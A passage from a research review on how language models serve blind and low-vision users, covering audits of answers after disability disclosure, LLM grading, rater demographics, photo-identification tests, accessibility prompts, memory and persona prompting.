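That average is hard to interpret. Each model answered only once per condition, and models rarely give the same answer twice. Most parts of the score also count only losses, such as using less notation, and ignore gains. Two answers to the same prompt would therefore show some loss too, and one answer per condition isn't enough to measure how much. Where the disclosure was an earlier conversation, the change of subject alone might have affected the answer.

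Two other results are less open to this objection. Reading level, which can move either way, fell by about 0.9 of a US school grade. When 100 people with relevant knowledge compared pairs of answers, they chose the one without a disclosure as giving better access to the subject 82% of the time. So the effect is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

This audit also includes the most recent models tested, though newer ones have since replaced them all. Upadhyay and colleagues tried Claude Sonnet 4.5, two versions of GPT-5.2 and two of Gemini 3 on 66 combinations of question and disclosure that had produced bad results from the open models. Of the 30 worst results, ten involved deafness, eight intellectual disability and two blindness. Upadhyay and colleagues suggest that models treat blindness as a matter of format and deafness as a matter of comprehension. That may be right, but the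 test used eleven kinds of disclosure equally often, so an even spread would have given each two or three of the 30. Blindness therefore looks about average, and deafness unusually bad. The combinations were chosen because they had gone wrong before, so they can't show how often these models fail in general.

A blind student who asks for a derivation needs the same content as anyone else, in a form that a screen reader can handle, but a blind cook who asks the butter question needs different content because the answer for sighted cooks doesn't work. An audit that counts every departure from the standard answer as a loss would mark down a good reply to the cook.

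### What models guess about the person asking

A disclosure might also change a model's other assumptions about the person. In *Who's Asking?*, Hari, Panda and colleagues (2025) gave eight open models the AccessEval questions and required them to guess whether each question's writer was male or female, low-income or high-income, urban or rural, less or more educated, and Western or non-Western.

A question about emergency savings gives no good reason to pick any of these. The models picked anyway in 59% of cases when the question was neutral. The rate ranged from 15% for a small Phi-4 model to 94% for Qwen2.5-72B. Mentioning a disability made little difference to how often most models guessed.

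Mentioning a disability did change some of the models' guesses about the writer. Llama-3.2-3B assumed the writer was poor in 93% of its guesses about questions that mentioned a mobility impairment, and in all of its guesses about questions that mentioned a genetic or developmental disorder. Other assumptions hardly changed, and the models mostly pictured a Western, urban, well-educated person whether or not the question mentioned a disability.

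Hari and colleagues didn't ask the models to guess whether the writer was disabled, which is the guess that matters most here, though they suggest it as future work. The models default to a standard person in other respects, so they plausibly assume a sighted one too, but this study doesn't show it. Instructing the models to choose may also have produced guesses that would never affect an ordinary answer.

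### Who graded the answers

Language models did nearly all the grading. In the audit by Dash and colleagues, GPT-4.1 drafted the questions, answered them, graded all the models' answers and received the top score. Its answers may have been the best, but models sometimes score their own writing too generously. A second judge, Qwen2.5-72B, agreed with it fairly well, at 0.71 for coverage and 0.63 for depth on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This shows that the two models applied the rubric in much the same way, but not that either would detect the problems a blind reader would.

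Panda and colleagues did more to check their judge. Three people marked 1,200 answers from two of the models, and the judge ranked the answers much as they did, with a correlation of 0.84. But the annotators followed the same instructions as the judge, including the stricter ones for questions about disability, so their agreement with it doesn't show whether the marking was fair.

Some of the judge's objections are debatable too. For example, it faulted Llama-3.1-8B for suggesting Be My Eyes for managing money, on the grounds that the app is for general assistance. A blind person might well use it to have a bank letter read out, though not everyone would want to show one to a stranger. Someone who uses the app could better assess whether the advice was bad.

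*ABLEIST* (Phutane, Jung and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-5 to check 2,820 AI-written conversations about job candidates for harms that disabled experts had helped define. At least one harm appeared in 99.7% of the conversations about disabled candidates, compared with 43.3% of those about candidates with no stated identity. Conversations about blind candidates in particular included remarks that treated their competence as dependent on technology.

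The three 2025 audits of answers and guesses aren't independent either. Srikant Panda is an author of all three, they use the same nine disability categories, and two use the same questions. None of the three had blind people try the advice. A blind tester might have given low marks to answers the judges liked, such as a correct list of gadgets, and high marks to a plain answer that worked.

### Should every answer cover every disability?

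Dash and colleagues argue that an inclusive system should cover all nine categories. If somebody asks how to make hospitals accessible and the answer only covers ramps, patients who are deaf or autistic may be harmed by the omission. Their argument is strong for a question like that, because the person asking has to plan for everyone.

The coverage score divides by nine disability categories, whatever the question. That is reasonable for 35 questions chosen to apply broadly, but less so when one person wants to do one thing. A 20-word sentence for each category would add 180 words to the butter reply, or about a minute of listening at ordinary speaking speed. Many screen reader users listen faster, but most of the added text would still be about other people's disabilities. Some of it would be padding, because it is hard to see what a speech impairment changes about browning butter. On everyday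 questions, answers would therefore score higher for getting longer.

Covering more categories also leaves less room for each one. A 512-token answer that divides its space equally among all nine categories has about 40 words for each, which is enough to name a screen reader but hardly enough to explain a technique.

Models also don't become thorough when a prompt asks them to. Dash and colleagues gave four mid-sized models a prompt that listed the nine categories and asked for each to be covered "where relevant". Coverage rose by only 0.03 to 0.05, which is less than half a category per answer. Panda and colleagues tested two models in six domains with prompts that listed suitable technologies for vision, hearing and speech impairments. Answers about speech mostly improved. Answers about vision got slightly worse in eight of the twelve comparisons, stayed the same in three and improved in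 one, and no score changed by more than 0.2 points out of 10. Models that already mention screen readers don't seem to gain much from prompts that list them.

The case for covering everyone is stronger if the alternative is to make disabled people speak up each time. Upadhyay and colleagues object to telling users to "just ask for full detail", because this gives the extra work to the person the model has failed. A blind cook who has to say she is blind before every recipe is doing the same kind of extra work.

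An answer can sometimes include a blind cook without naming any disability. "Cook the butter until it is golden brown, smells nutty and has nearly stopped sizzling" is seven words longer than the version that gives only the colour. A blind cook can use it, and so can a sighted one whose pan is too dark to show the colour. It might still score zero for coverage because it doesn't mention blind people. For everyday advice, wording like this seems a better aim than a paragraph for each disability.

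Sometimes the assistant also needs to know something about the user. Setting a lamp timer by touch takes quite different instructions from setting it by eye, and giving everyone both would make the answer long again. The assistant could ask, or remember what the user said before. For *When Disability Disclosure Travels*, Taheri, Carrington and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 disabled adults in the United States about this, five of whom were blind or had low vision. Participants tended to tell assistants what they needed for the task without naming their condition. Memory features saved them from repeating themselves, but also carried information about their disabilities into conversations where it didn't belong.

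## Why do language models write for sighted readers by default?

Audits can show that a model's answers leave blind people out, but not why. There are four likely causes. People mostly write instructions for readers who can see. The people who rate a model's answers during training may be mostly sighted. Without information about a user, a model answers for the most likely kind of user, who is sighted. The photographs and questions that developers use to train and test models rarely come from BLV people. Some evidence supports each cause, but none of the studies below shows that the cause it examines produces advice like the butter reply.

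### Instructions written for people who can see

Microsoft's official guide to inserting a table in Word tells readers to click Insert and select Table, and marks both on screenshots. *Finding the Signal in the Noise* uses the guide to show how tutorials presuppose sight, noting that it gives no equivalent keyboard shortcuts or steps for a screen reader. The task doesn't require a mouse, since pressing Alt, N and T in turn opens the same menu in Word for Windows.

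Videos can leave even more unsaid, because a cook on camera can say "until it's this colour" and show the colour. In *Mind The Gap (MTG-AD)*, Venugopalan, Tan and colleagues (2026) had professional teams, each pairing a sighted writer with a blind one, add spoken descriptions to 433 YouTube videos. The videos averaged five minutes, and the teams added about 19 descriptions to each, fitted into pauses in the speech. They rejected another 92 videos, mostly because non-stop talking left no room. Nearly half the videos they described were vlogs, so the figure of 19 is only a rough guide to how much a how-to video conveys only visually.

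In the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next word in a passage (strictly, the next token, which may be part of a word). It assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave the actual next word. The training software then adjusts the model to make such penalties smaller. Over many passages, the average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each continuation occurs.

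In an invented set of 100 recipes, "cook the butter until" is followed by a colour 90 times, a nutty smell eight times and the end of the sizzling twice. A model predicts these recipes best by giving the three continuations probabilities of 90%, 8% and 2%. When it writes an answer, a setting called temperature can make the likeliest words even more likely. At a temperature of 0.5, the software squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 100%, which raises colour from 90% to just over 99% and leaves less than 1% for smell and sound combined.

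The probability a model gives to each possible next word also depends on the preceding text. After a post on a blind cooks' forum, a model would be much more likely to describe how butter smells and sizzles. So it may have learned the non-visual technique and still not mention it when someone asks about butter without mentioning blindness.

This part of training is well understood, but we don't know whether it shaped the butter reply. *Finding the Signal in the Noise* describes the tutorials but doesn't examine how training on them affects a model. Researchers would have to count the visual and non-visual cues in a training collection, or change the mix and see whether the model's advice changes.

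### Who rates the answers

After training a language model to predict the next word, developers commonly show people two answers to the same question and ask which is better. A second model, the preference model, learns to predict their choices by scoring each answer. The probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is usually calculated as 1/(1 + e^−(*a* − *b*)), where *a* and *b* are the two scores. Developers then train the language model to write answers that score highly.

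A small minority of raters hardly affects these scores. For example, one rater in 100 might be blind and never pick an answer that gives only the colour, while the sighted raters pick it over a longer, more inclusive answer 60% of the time. The colour-only answer would then win 59.4% of the comparisons. The preference model would score it 0.38 points higher than the inclusive answer, instead of 0.41 with sighted raters alone, so the assistant would still learn to write colour-only answers.

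Two surveys of people who do related work had very different results. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), 324 crowdworkers tried to make Anthropic's models misbehave and chose the more harmful of two replies. Anthropic used those choices to train a preference model. Of the 115 workers who filled in a survey, one reported difficulty with vision and 106 reported no disability. But the other 209 didn't answer, and Anthropic separately collected choices about helpfulness, which matter more here.

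In *STAR* (2024), a later project, people tried to make a chatbot break rules and judged whether it had. Of these participants, 12.5% reported a vision disability and only 45.7% reported no disability. The published figures don't define "vision", so the 12.5% may include people whose glasses correct their sight. Even so, the figures give reason to doubt that every pool of raters is almost entirely sighted.

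Ganguli and colleagues recruited all but 17 of their workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which may help explain the low number they reported. *A Labeling Task Design for Supporting Algorithmic Needs* (2022) cites earlier research that found the platform poorly accessible to disabled people. Blindness is also uncommon, so even a pool that matched the general population would contain few blind raters.

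Some evidence suggests that who does the rating matters. In *STAR*, raters who belonged to the racial or gender group concerned judged that the chatbot broke the hate-speech rule in 50% of dialogues, compared with 40% for other raters. The closest comparison of blind and sighted people comes from *Accessible Visualization via Natural Language Descriptions* (2021), in which 30 blind and 90 sighted readers ranked descriptions of the same 15 charts. *Querying Multimodal Scientific Papers with AI* (Chheda-Kothary, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two groups differed significantly in which kinds of content they found most useful.

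Blind raters couldn't simply replace sighted ones, at least where pictures are involved. Venugopalan and colleagues had eight sighted people and seven blind or low-vision people rate audio descriptions of videos. The sighted raters could check each description against the picture. The blind and low-vision raters could tell whether the soundtrack made sense without the picture, but had to judge accuracy by whether the narration was plausible and consistent.

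Blind and low-vision people also disagree with one another. Participants in *Are Large Vision-Language Models Ready to Guide Blind and Low-Vision Individuals?* (2025) were divided over how much detail a description should give. The project based its guidelines on blind and low-vision people's views, but sighted annotators built the preference dataset. The annotators for *DisaBench* (2026), a test of disability-related harms, had expertise in fields such as accessibility and collectively had lived experience of several disabilities, including low vision. In 27.2% of cases, pairs of them still disagreed on whether an answer was harmful.

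So raters' circumstances can change their judgments, but the effect on everyday advice is untested. These studies didn't compare blind and sighted people's ratings of the same cooking instructions, or train an assistant on each group's choices.

### The likeliest user

A visual answer isn't necessarily best when someone asks about butter, even if the safest guess, without other information, is that they can see. Suppose 2% of the people asking are blind and get nothing from an answer that gives only the colour. Adding the smell and the sound makes the answer better on average unless the extra words reduce its value to each sighted reader by more than about a fiftieth, which seems unlikely for butter. Guessing whether the reader can see matters more for the lamp timer, because no single short answer suits everyone.

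According to *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (2024), when the user is unknown, a preference-trained model gives an answer that reflects the preferences common to everyone it learned from. If so, the "likeliest user" is partly a blend of the raters, and the two causes overlap.

A model might also assume a more specific kind of user. *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (2024) tested for this by comparing the labels that models gave to texts with and without instructions to answer as a particular kind of person. It assumed that the instruction that changed the labels least was closest to the default. Instructions to answer as a non-binary person changed the labels more than instructions to answer as a man or a woman, but such instructions generally had little effect, and no clear default person emerged. The guessing test by Hari and colleagues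 did not include disability.

Researchers can also look for the guess inside the model. A model turns each message into lists of numbers, and a linear probe is a simple formula that estimates a trait of the user from them. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) used probes and other methods on three models, covering 13 demographic groups. Stereotyped cues led all three models to make assumptions about gender that differed from what the user had explicitly stated. The researchers countered this effect by steering, which means using the probe to shift the internal numbers towards the user's real group.

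Some people who told ChatGPT they were blind still got visual instructions. If sight works like gender, this could be partly because other cues in the conversation outweighed what they said. That is speculation until someone builds a probe for sight.

### Photographs and tests

The clearest measurements come from research on photographs. For *It's trained by non-disabled people*, Garg, Tang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 86 blind and low-vision adults in the United States in March 2025, all regular users of AI that describes images. More than three-quarters used it at least weekly to identify products such as food and toiletries. The error they reported most often was a caption that was accurate but left out something critical. For example, one respondent learned that a product was "beans" but not what kind. The paper's title comes from another respondent, who blamed the tools' problems on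 models trained by non-disabled people.

Two-thirds of those who answered said taking a good photograph was the hardest part. The apps' feedback often helps only someone who can see the picture. "You have to tell someone how to fix it," said one respondent, who pointed out that many users have been blind since birth.

Garg and colleagues then tested four models on 1,859 product photographs taken by blind people. The photographs came from VizWiz, a public collection that researchers often use. A caption counted as correct only if it gave the product, brand and variety.

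| Model | Clear photographs (729) | Photographs with any fault (1,130) | Photographs with several faults (670) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 98.5% | 74.9% | 69.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.7% | 71.7% | 66.9% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 86.1% | 44.1% | 36.1% |
| Molmo 72B | 86.8% | 36.1% | 27.8% |

The faults in the photographs were mainly blur, bad framing and rotation. Gemini described a can of kidney beans in a blurred photograph as sliced strawberries in syrup. When part of the label was out of frame, all four models mistook a 12-pack of Sprite Zero for another brand. Sprite presumably appeared many times in their training data, and the models identified most products in clear photographs, so a lack of training data on the products can't explain most of the drop in accuracy.

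The comparison with people favors the people. The researchers dropped any photograph they couldn't identify with confidence, could consult other people's captions and search online, and needed more than three months for the work. The results therefore show that the faulty photographs contained enough information for a careful person, not that someone glancing at them quickly would have done much better.

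Garg and colleagues suspect that the models were trained mostly on sharp images and never learned to handle blur, but they didn't test this. Molmo's training includes overlapping crops of images, which should have prepared it for bad framing, but it still identified only half of the products in photographs where framing was the only problem.

Karamolegkou, Nikandrou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users*, offer indirect evidence about the effect of training. They gave nine models questions that blind people had asked about their own photographs, also from VizWiz. The two models trained on VizWiz questions scored highest, at 75.6% and 72.2%, and the next best scored 65.1%. But the models differed in many other ways, and the top two may simply have learned the style of that test. When the questions were translated into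 34 other languages, those two models' scores fell to 16.9% and 30.7%.

Another of their examples is the liquid level indicator, which sighted cooks rarely own. It hangs on the rim of a cup and beeps or vibrates when the cup is nearly full. A model shown one on video answered "measuring cup".

Tests affect which faults developers find. Garg and colleagues note that earlier projects often labelled poor photographs "other", excluded them or left them for later. The choice of test questions matters too. Chheda-Kothary and colleagues watched five blind or low-vision (BLV) scientists and five sighted scientists question ChatGPT and Gemini about research papers. Figures or tables were the subject of 49% of the BLV group's questions, while 56% of questions from the sighted group, who could look at the figures, concerned methods or findings. The percentages are rough because the study had only ten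 participants, from different fields, but a test based only on the sighted group's questions would give less weight to what the BLV group needed.

Automatic scoring doesn't avoid the problem. *Context Matters for Image Descriptions for Accessibility* (2022) found, in a study with blind and low-vision participants, that a description's usefulness depends on where the image appears, and a common type of automatic score doesn't account for this.

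The photograph results support this cause only by analogy when it comes to advice, because misreading a can in a photograph is different from assuming that the user can see. And although a test can fail to reveal that a model writes about colour, it can't cause the model to do so.

### Telling the causes apart

The remedy depends on the cause. If a model never learned non-visual techniques, retrieval might supply them. If it learned them but defaults to a sighted user, one sentence from the user correcting that could be enough. If raters' preferences trained it to produce short visual answers, it might omit the non-visual parts even when its sources include them.

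An experiment could separate these possibilities by starting with several identical copies of an open model and changing one thing at a time.

| Suspected cause | What to change | Result that would support it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual instructions | Train one copy further on non-visual guides and another on the same amount of ordinary guides | The copy with non-visual guides gives more usable advice, even to users who say nothing about themselves | More non-visual text in training, or retrieval |
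| Sighted raters | Have BLV and sighted people choose between the same pairs of answers, and train a copy on each group's choices | The copy trained on BLV people's choices gives more usable advice | More BLV raters, on platforms they can use |
| A guess that the user can see | Steer the model's internal picture of the user from sighted to blind, leaving the question alone | The advice becomes non-visual | Asking the user, or remembering what they have said |
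| Unsuitable tests | Choose the best of several versions with an ordinary test, then with one that BLV people wrote | The two tests pick different versions | Tests based on BLV people's own tasks |

Every copy would answer the same few hundred everyday questions, and blind people would try to follow the answers without knowing which copy had produced them. The researchers should also ask each copy directly how a blind cook can tell when butter has browned. If a copy answered that well but relied on visual cues when the question didn't mention blindness, this would show that it could describe the nonvisual technique but didn't offer it by default.

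Steering matters because adding "I am blind" to the question changes both what the model infers about the user and the words it is continuing. In *Implicit Personalization in Language Models*, Jin, Heil and colleagues (2024) address a similar difficulty with a method that estimates how much an inferred background changes an answer when researchers can't set the inference directly.

The causes may also work together, so one more copy of the model should be trained on both the non-visual guides and the BLV people's choices. Non-visual guides might teach a model to mention the nutty smell, but sighted raters' choices might then train it to stop. In that case, changing both the guides and the raters could achieve a lot, even though changing either alone would achieve little.

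## Does it help to say that you are blind, or to ask for accessible answers?

Blind people already tell assistants that they are blind, or ask for answers that work without sight, with mixed results. If an assistant gives visual advice only because it assumes that the user can see, either approach should fix the problem without retraining the model.

For *Finding the Signal in the Noise*, Satwik Ram Kodandaram and four colleagues interviewed 14 blind people about getting help with computer tasks, such as fixing software, setting up a screen reader or coping with an update that had changed a program. The participants were aged 33 to 73. Ten mainly used JAWS, a screen reader for Windows, and four used VoiceOver, the screen reader built into Apple's computers and phones. All used an AI tool every day, in most cases ChatGPT, and all had used forums where blind people help each other. The interviews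 lasted 45 to 60 minutes, and the researchers encouraged people to demonstrate problems as well as describe them. Nearly all the participants rated their screen reader skills as intermediate or expert, so beginners may have a harder time than these results suggest.

### What happened when they asked

The user in the study's Excel exchange said they were blind and asked for screen reader instructions in the same message, but ChatGPT still suggested clicking a green button. Another participant said that even when she tells an assistant she is blind, it sometimes tells her to look at the screenshot.

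Screenshots may be part of the problem. Participants often uploaded one instead of typing out what was wrong, which gave the model many colours and positions to mention. The study didn't test whether the same questions got better answers without a screenshot.

Participants also described other difficulties with getting what they asked for:

| Problem | Participants who reported it (of 14) |
|---|---|
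| Struggling to find the right way to ask | 11 |
| Repeating their setup in every new chat | 7 |
| Details from an old chat turning up in an unrelated one | 6 |
| The assistant ignoring an explicit instruction | 5 |
| Long answers, even after asking for short steps | 4 |

These are counts of people, not of answers, so five people reporting ignored instructions doesn't mean that assistants ignore 36% of instructions. Some of the other nine may have had the same experience without mentioning it.

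The ignored instructions were mostly about format. People asked for separate steps and got a paragraph with several actions in one sentence, such as "open settings, click accessibility, then change the option". The woman who gave this example said that by the time she had finished the first action, she had forgotten the others and had to listen again.

Some answers were useless even though they contained no visual cues. One participant was repeatedly told to go into the settings and change something, and had to keep asking which setting. Others were directed to menu items that didn't exist, and had to search the whole menu with a screen reader to be sure. Assistants also suggested resetting a program to its defaults, which one man refused to do because it could wipe out the settings he relied on. Telling a model that you are blind doesn't give it the right menu path. Nine of the 14 participants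 said bad experiences had made them limit their use of AI tools, although all of them still used the tools daily.

Users often blame themselves for poor answers. *From Practice to Perception*, a talk by Das that draws on 19 interviews by Adnin and Das, quotes one user who said, "I gave it a bad prompt. It's my fault." The Excel exchange suggests that this is sometimes too harsh, since that user had supplied the relevant facts. When the assistant started making assumptions, some interviewees reminded it of the original task. But answers sometimes got worse once a chat passed five to ten messages, and starting a new chat meant explaining everything again.

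### Naming the software and asking for keystrokes

Suppose a blind person asks how to sort an Excel list by date and adds, "I'm blind, so please make the answer accessible." They haven't said which computer or screen reader they use, and "accessible" could mean short, simple, neatly formatted or free of visual cues. An answer in plain words under clear headings would arguably comply, but it could still send the user to an icon at the top of the screen.

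A more specific request would be: "I use JAWS with Excel on Windows. Give me keystrokes only, one step per line, and tell me what I should hear if it worked." This makes it fairly clear that a good answer should tell the user to move to any date in the column and press Alt, A, S and A, one after the other. It should then tell them to go down the column with the arrow key and listen to check that the dates run from oldest to newest.

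| Part of the request | What it should prevent |
|---|---|
| "JAWS" | Commands for VoiceOver or another screen reader |
| "Excel on Windows" | Mac shortcuts, which are different |
| "Keystrokes only" | "Click the green button" |
| "One step per line" | Several actions in one sentence |
| "What I should hear" | Having to guess whether a step worked |

Interview participants wanted most of these things. Ten preferred structured steps, and one asked for this kind of audible check. But nobody has tested this pair of requests, and a specific request can still fail, as it did for the woman who asked ChatGPT how to set a lamp timer.

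Naming a screen reader is also not much use in a question about cooking. A cook asking about butter would do better to say what she can perceive and what equipment she has, for example that she has no useful sight but owns a talking thermometer.

### Comparing answers with and without the request

Interviews can show that someone got a bad answer after disclosing their blindness, but not whether disclosure helped. An answer with one visual cue might have had six if the user hadn't mentioned being blind. To find out, researchers have to ask the same question with and without the disclosure.

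Dash and colleagues wrote an accessibility instruction as a possible fix, but the prompt, which listed nine disability categories, barely raised coverage. The test was separate from their main audit and appears in the paper's appendix.

Even with the prompt, the average answer from each of the four models covered only 5.1 to 5.5 of the nine categories. This is surprisingly low, because the prompt in effect gave the models the marking scheme. Perhaps the answers left out categories that seemed irrelevant, or reached the 512-token limit, if it still applied.

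This test can't show whether a blind user should ask for accessible answers. The researchers report how coverage changed but not how depth changed, so the advice on vision may have become more or less practical. The prompt also first tells the model that it is an accessibility expert, which may have affected the answers by itself. Finally, the test used the same general questions as the main audit.

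In the closest test of disclosure, Upadhyay and colleagues found that answers to academic and professional questions became less technical after the user mentioned a disability. A one-line statement changed the answers less than an earlier exchange about something like screen reader settings, and 20 of the 30 worst results from commercial models followed such an exchange. An earlier exchange also changes the subject and length of the conversation, so the disability may not fully explain the difference.

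In one example, a model explained the Higgs boson with mathematics when the user disclosed nothing, but as a ripple in an invisible medium when the user disclosed being blind and using a screen reader. But when a user who coded by voice asked how a type of blood pressure drug works, the answer was as technical as it was without the disclosure. The subject may matter as much as the disclosure here, because equations are easy to drop and an explanation of a drug has few of them.

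Neither study had blind people try to follow a model's answers to an everyday question, such as the one about butter, asked both with and without mentioning that the user was blind.

### What accessibility instructions do for web pages

Tests of accessibility instructions for web pages are much larger, because software can check part of the result. It can detect a button with no label for a screen reader to announce, or grey text that is too faint against its background. So researchers can test hundreds of pages without recruiting anyone.

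Microsoft's *A11y LLM Eval report* ("a11y" is programmers' shorthand for "accessibility") covers eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model built 32 pages or parts of pages, such as a shopping site's home page or a group of checkboxes, five times. A page passed only if the software found no failures. The models then repeated the work with different amounts of guidance. The most detailed guidance was a "skill", a package of instructions, examples and sometimes small programs that a model can consult for a particular kind of task.

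| Guidance | Pages that passed |
|---|---|
| None | 12% |
| "Minimal" instructions | 37% |
| "Basic" instructions | 60% |
| A skill | 82% |
| The same skill, followed by a review of the page | 86% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best with the skill, though it had passed only 8% of the time without guidance. It must already have been able to write accessible pages, since a set of instructions was enough to make it do so. With the skill, the models processed about 2.7 times as much input text as they did without guidance, even before the review. A pass covers only what the software checked for, and *AI-generated accessibility, an update*, a blog post about the project, stresses that people still have to test pages by hand.

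The gains look smaller on complete websites. In *Can Vibe Coding Produce Accessible Websites*, Huq, Haider and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build 90 course catalogues, meal planners and travel journals. A coding agent is a program that lets a model write, run and correct code with little supervision. The researchers did not mention accessibility to the agents, and all 90 sites had accessibility violations. The researchers could read summaries of the model's reasoning for 81 sites, and accessibility came up in 39 of those summaries, but no agent ran an accessibility check.

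The researchers then repeated 24 of the builds with a general accessibility skill. The average accessibility score rose from 88.1 to 92.1 out of 100. Nineteen sites improved and five got worse, but none became fully accessible. The sites' pass rate on functional tests fell from 97% to 78%, and for the meal planners it fell from 93% to 63%. A narrower skill covering only colour contrast raised the accessibility score about as much and lowered the functional pass rate by only three points.

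Much of the improvement may have come from better contrast, which helps many people with low vision but not people with no sight. Half of the accessibility score depends on the share of page elements with a violation. With the general skill, the share of elements that failed on contrast dropped from 12.5% to 4.6%, which could by itself add almost four points to the score, nearly the whole gain.

Three blind testers tried one site of each type in both versions. They reported 38 problems in total on the original sites and 32 on the sites built with the general skill. The number fell in five of the nine comparisons, stayed the same in three and rose in one. This is mildly encouraging, but the agents build a different site each time. When Huq and colleagues ran identical setups three times, the best and worst accessibility scores differed by 6.6 points on average, more than the skill added. The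 gain is visible only when averaged over many sites. Similarly, a blind user who adds a sentence to one question and gets a better answer can't tell whether the sentence improved it.

Asking for accessibility can also do harm. Some agents gave buttons longer screen-reader descriptions that no longer included the words shown on the button. These may help a blind user, but when someone who controls the computer by voice says the words they see, nothing happens. Dash and colleagues cite a study of AI-written Android apps in which explicitly asking for accessibility could increase the number of errors.

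This is only indirect evidence about advice. Web pages have a detailed published standard, the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, which presumably appears many times in models' training data, but a task like browning butter has no such standard. A coding agent can also run a checker and correct the errors it finds, whereas an assistant giving advice can correct a failed step only if the user reports it. Even for web pages, automatic checks are incomplete. *Large Language Models for Web Accessibility* (Aljedaani and Mollik, 2026) reviewed 33 studies (the abstract says 38) and found that many of the evaluations didn't directly involve disabled people.

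Two points probably do carry over: a model may be able to do something but not do it until someone asks, and detailed guidance works better than a general request. Developers can put such guidance in the system prompt so that users don't have to write it. Whether this would make everyday advice more usable is an open question.

### Saved preferences and memory

The seven people who complained of repeating themselves had to name their screen reader, its version, their operating system and their browser before they could ask anything. One said he was tired by the time he had finished describing his setup. Another participant forgot to mention that she used Windows and got instructions for a Mac.

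Assistants can now store some of this information. ChatGPT's memory feature keeps facts from earlier chats, and users can create a custom version of ChatGPT with standing instructions. Either could save a JAWS user from describing their setup every day. But participants found these features hard to reach and set up without technical knowledge, and one believed that her version had no memory. Eight of the 14 wanted something simpler, a profile where they could enter their setup once (for example, "JAWS with Chrome") and get answers to match.

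An AI's memory of earlier chats can also cause errors. One man asked about JAWS and got an answer with VoiceOver steps mixed in, apparently because he had asked about his iPhone in an older chat. He went through the menus several times, thinking he had missed something. He found the mismatch only by trying the steps, whereas a sighted user might have noticed it at a glance.

Kodandaram and colleagues treat this as leakage because ChatGPT isn't expected to retain earlier sessions. But they also mention its memory feature, so the assistant may have been using a stored fact. If so, the fact was true, since the man did use VoiceOver on his phone, but it was irrelevant to the computer he was asking about. A single profile that lists "JAWS and VoiceOver" could lead to the same mistake, so it would be better to store a setup for each device. The profile would also need updating, since shortcuts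 can change between versions of a program.

The interviews show that people want saved profiles, which would save typing, but the study did not compare answers with and without one. Even if a profile correctly named the user's screen reader, the AI could still answer "click the green button", as it did to the Excel user's message.

### The costs of telling

Saying that you are blind takes little effort when it works the first time. When it doesn't, you have to do extra work that a sighted user with the same question doesn't. You have to listen to the answer, find the step that needs sight, explain the problem and listen to another answer.

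Telling an AI tool that you are blind also carries a privacy risk. People in the interviews that Das describes were unsure how AI tools store what users tell them, for how long and for what purpose. Some thought their chats went into a huge database that the tool searches for answers. These models don't quite work that way, but the worry is reasonable because companies may keep chats and use some of them for training. A tool that remembers past chats can also bring up a user's blindness where they don't want it mentioned, such as when helping with a job application.

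The third drawback is the risk of a worse answer. The results from Upadhyay and colleagues give some reason for caution on technical subjects. A blind student could sensibly ask for "the full derivation, with equations my screen reader can read", but the experiment compared only answers with and without a disclosure, so it doesn't show whether such wording restores the lost quality. For everyday tasks, the risk seems smaller than the benefit. An answer that relies on colour is already useless to a blind cook, so adding a sentence to disclose blindness is worthwhile even if it works only some of the time.

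Users can sometimes get accessible answers without saying that they are blind. The people Taheri and colleagues interviewed tended to state what they needed and leave out their condition. "Give me keystrokes only" reveals very little, since plenty of sighted people prefer the keyboard. Naming JAWS reveals much more, and the user who got no equations for Black–Scholes had only asked about JAWS settings. A sighted cook with a dark pan could also ask, "How can I tell by smell and sound when the butter is brown?"

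But that question is easiest to ask if you already suspect that butter's smell and sound change as it browns. Someone who lost their sight last month may not know which cues to ask about. They can still say "I'm blind", although that is a much vaguer request and reveals more about them.

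## Does giving the model a persona help?

A user who doesn't know which cues to ask about could ask the model to answer as someone who does. This kind of instruction, called a persona prompt, can go in the user's message or in the system prompt, and people use it for quite different purposes.

| Who the model plays | Sample prompt | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|
| An expert | "You are a vision rehabilitation therapist. Explain how to tell when butter has browned." | The answer draws on what therapists teach |
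| A blind person giving advice | "You are a blind cook. Tell me how you brown butter." | The answer starts from touch, sound and smell |
| A blind person testing something | "You are blind. Try to follow this recipe and say where you get stuck." | The developer finds faults before real users do |

A model that writes convincingly as a therapist might still be bad at predicting where a blind cook would get stuck, so each use of a persona needs its own evidence.

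### The expert

Nobody seems to have published a direct test of whether an expert persona makes advice more usable for blind and low-vision people. One prompt in *Are Large Vision-Language Models Ready to Guide Blind and Low-Vision Individuals?* tells a model that it is an expert at answering blind and low-vision users. But like the accessibility-expert prompt that Dash and colleagues used, it mixes the role with other instructions, so the results can't show what the role contributed. In *Say It My Way* (Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues, 2026), 11 blind people tried different ways of steering Be My AI, and some told the app that they were blind. The researchers liken this to giving the app a role and suggest role prompts as a strategy, but they didn't test them.

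A test would have to separate the effect of the role from the effect of the facts that come with it. The prompt "You are a vision rehabilitation therapist helping a blind student" gives the model a role and also the fact that the student is blind, which alone might improve the answer. The test should compare this prompt with one that mentions the blind student but not the therapist.

The closest evidence is about personas of other kinds of expert. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, on 1,140 questions, with and without roles such as cardiologist or corporate lawyer. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, marked the anonymised answers out of five. The table compares answers given without a role to answers given in the role that software picked as the most suitable of 38.

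| | No role | Best-fitting role |
|---|---|---|
| Depth of expertise | 3.64 | 3.92 |
| Clarity | 4.90 | 4.55 |
| Accuracy | 4.05 | 4.01 |
| Average of all six marks | 4.39 | 4.38 |

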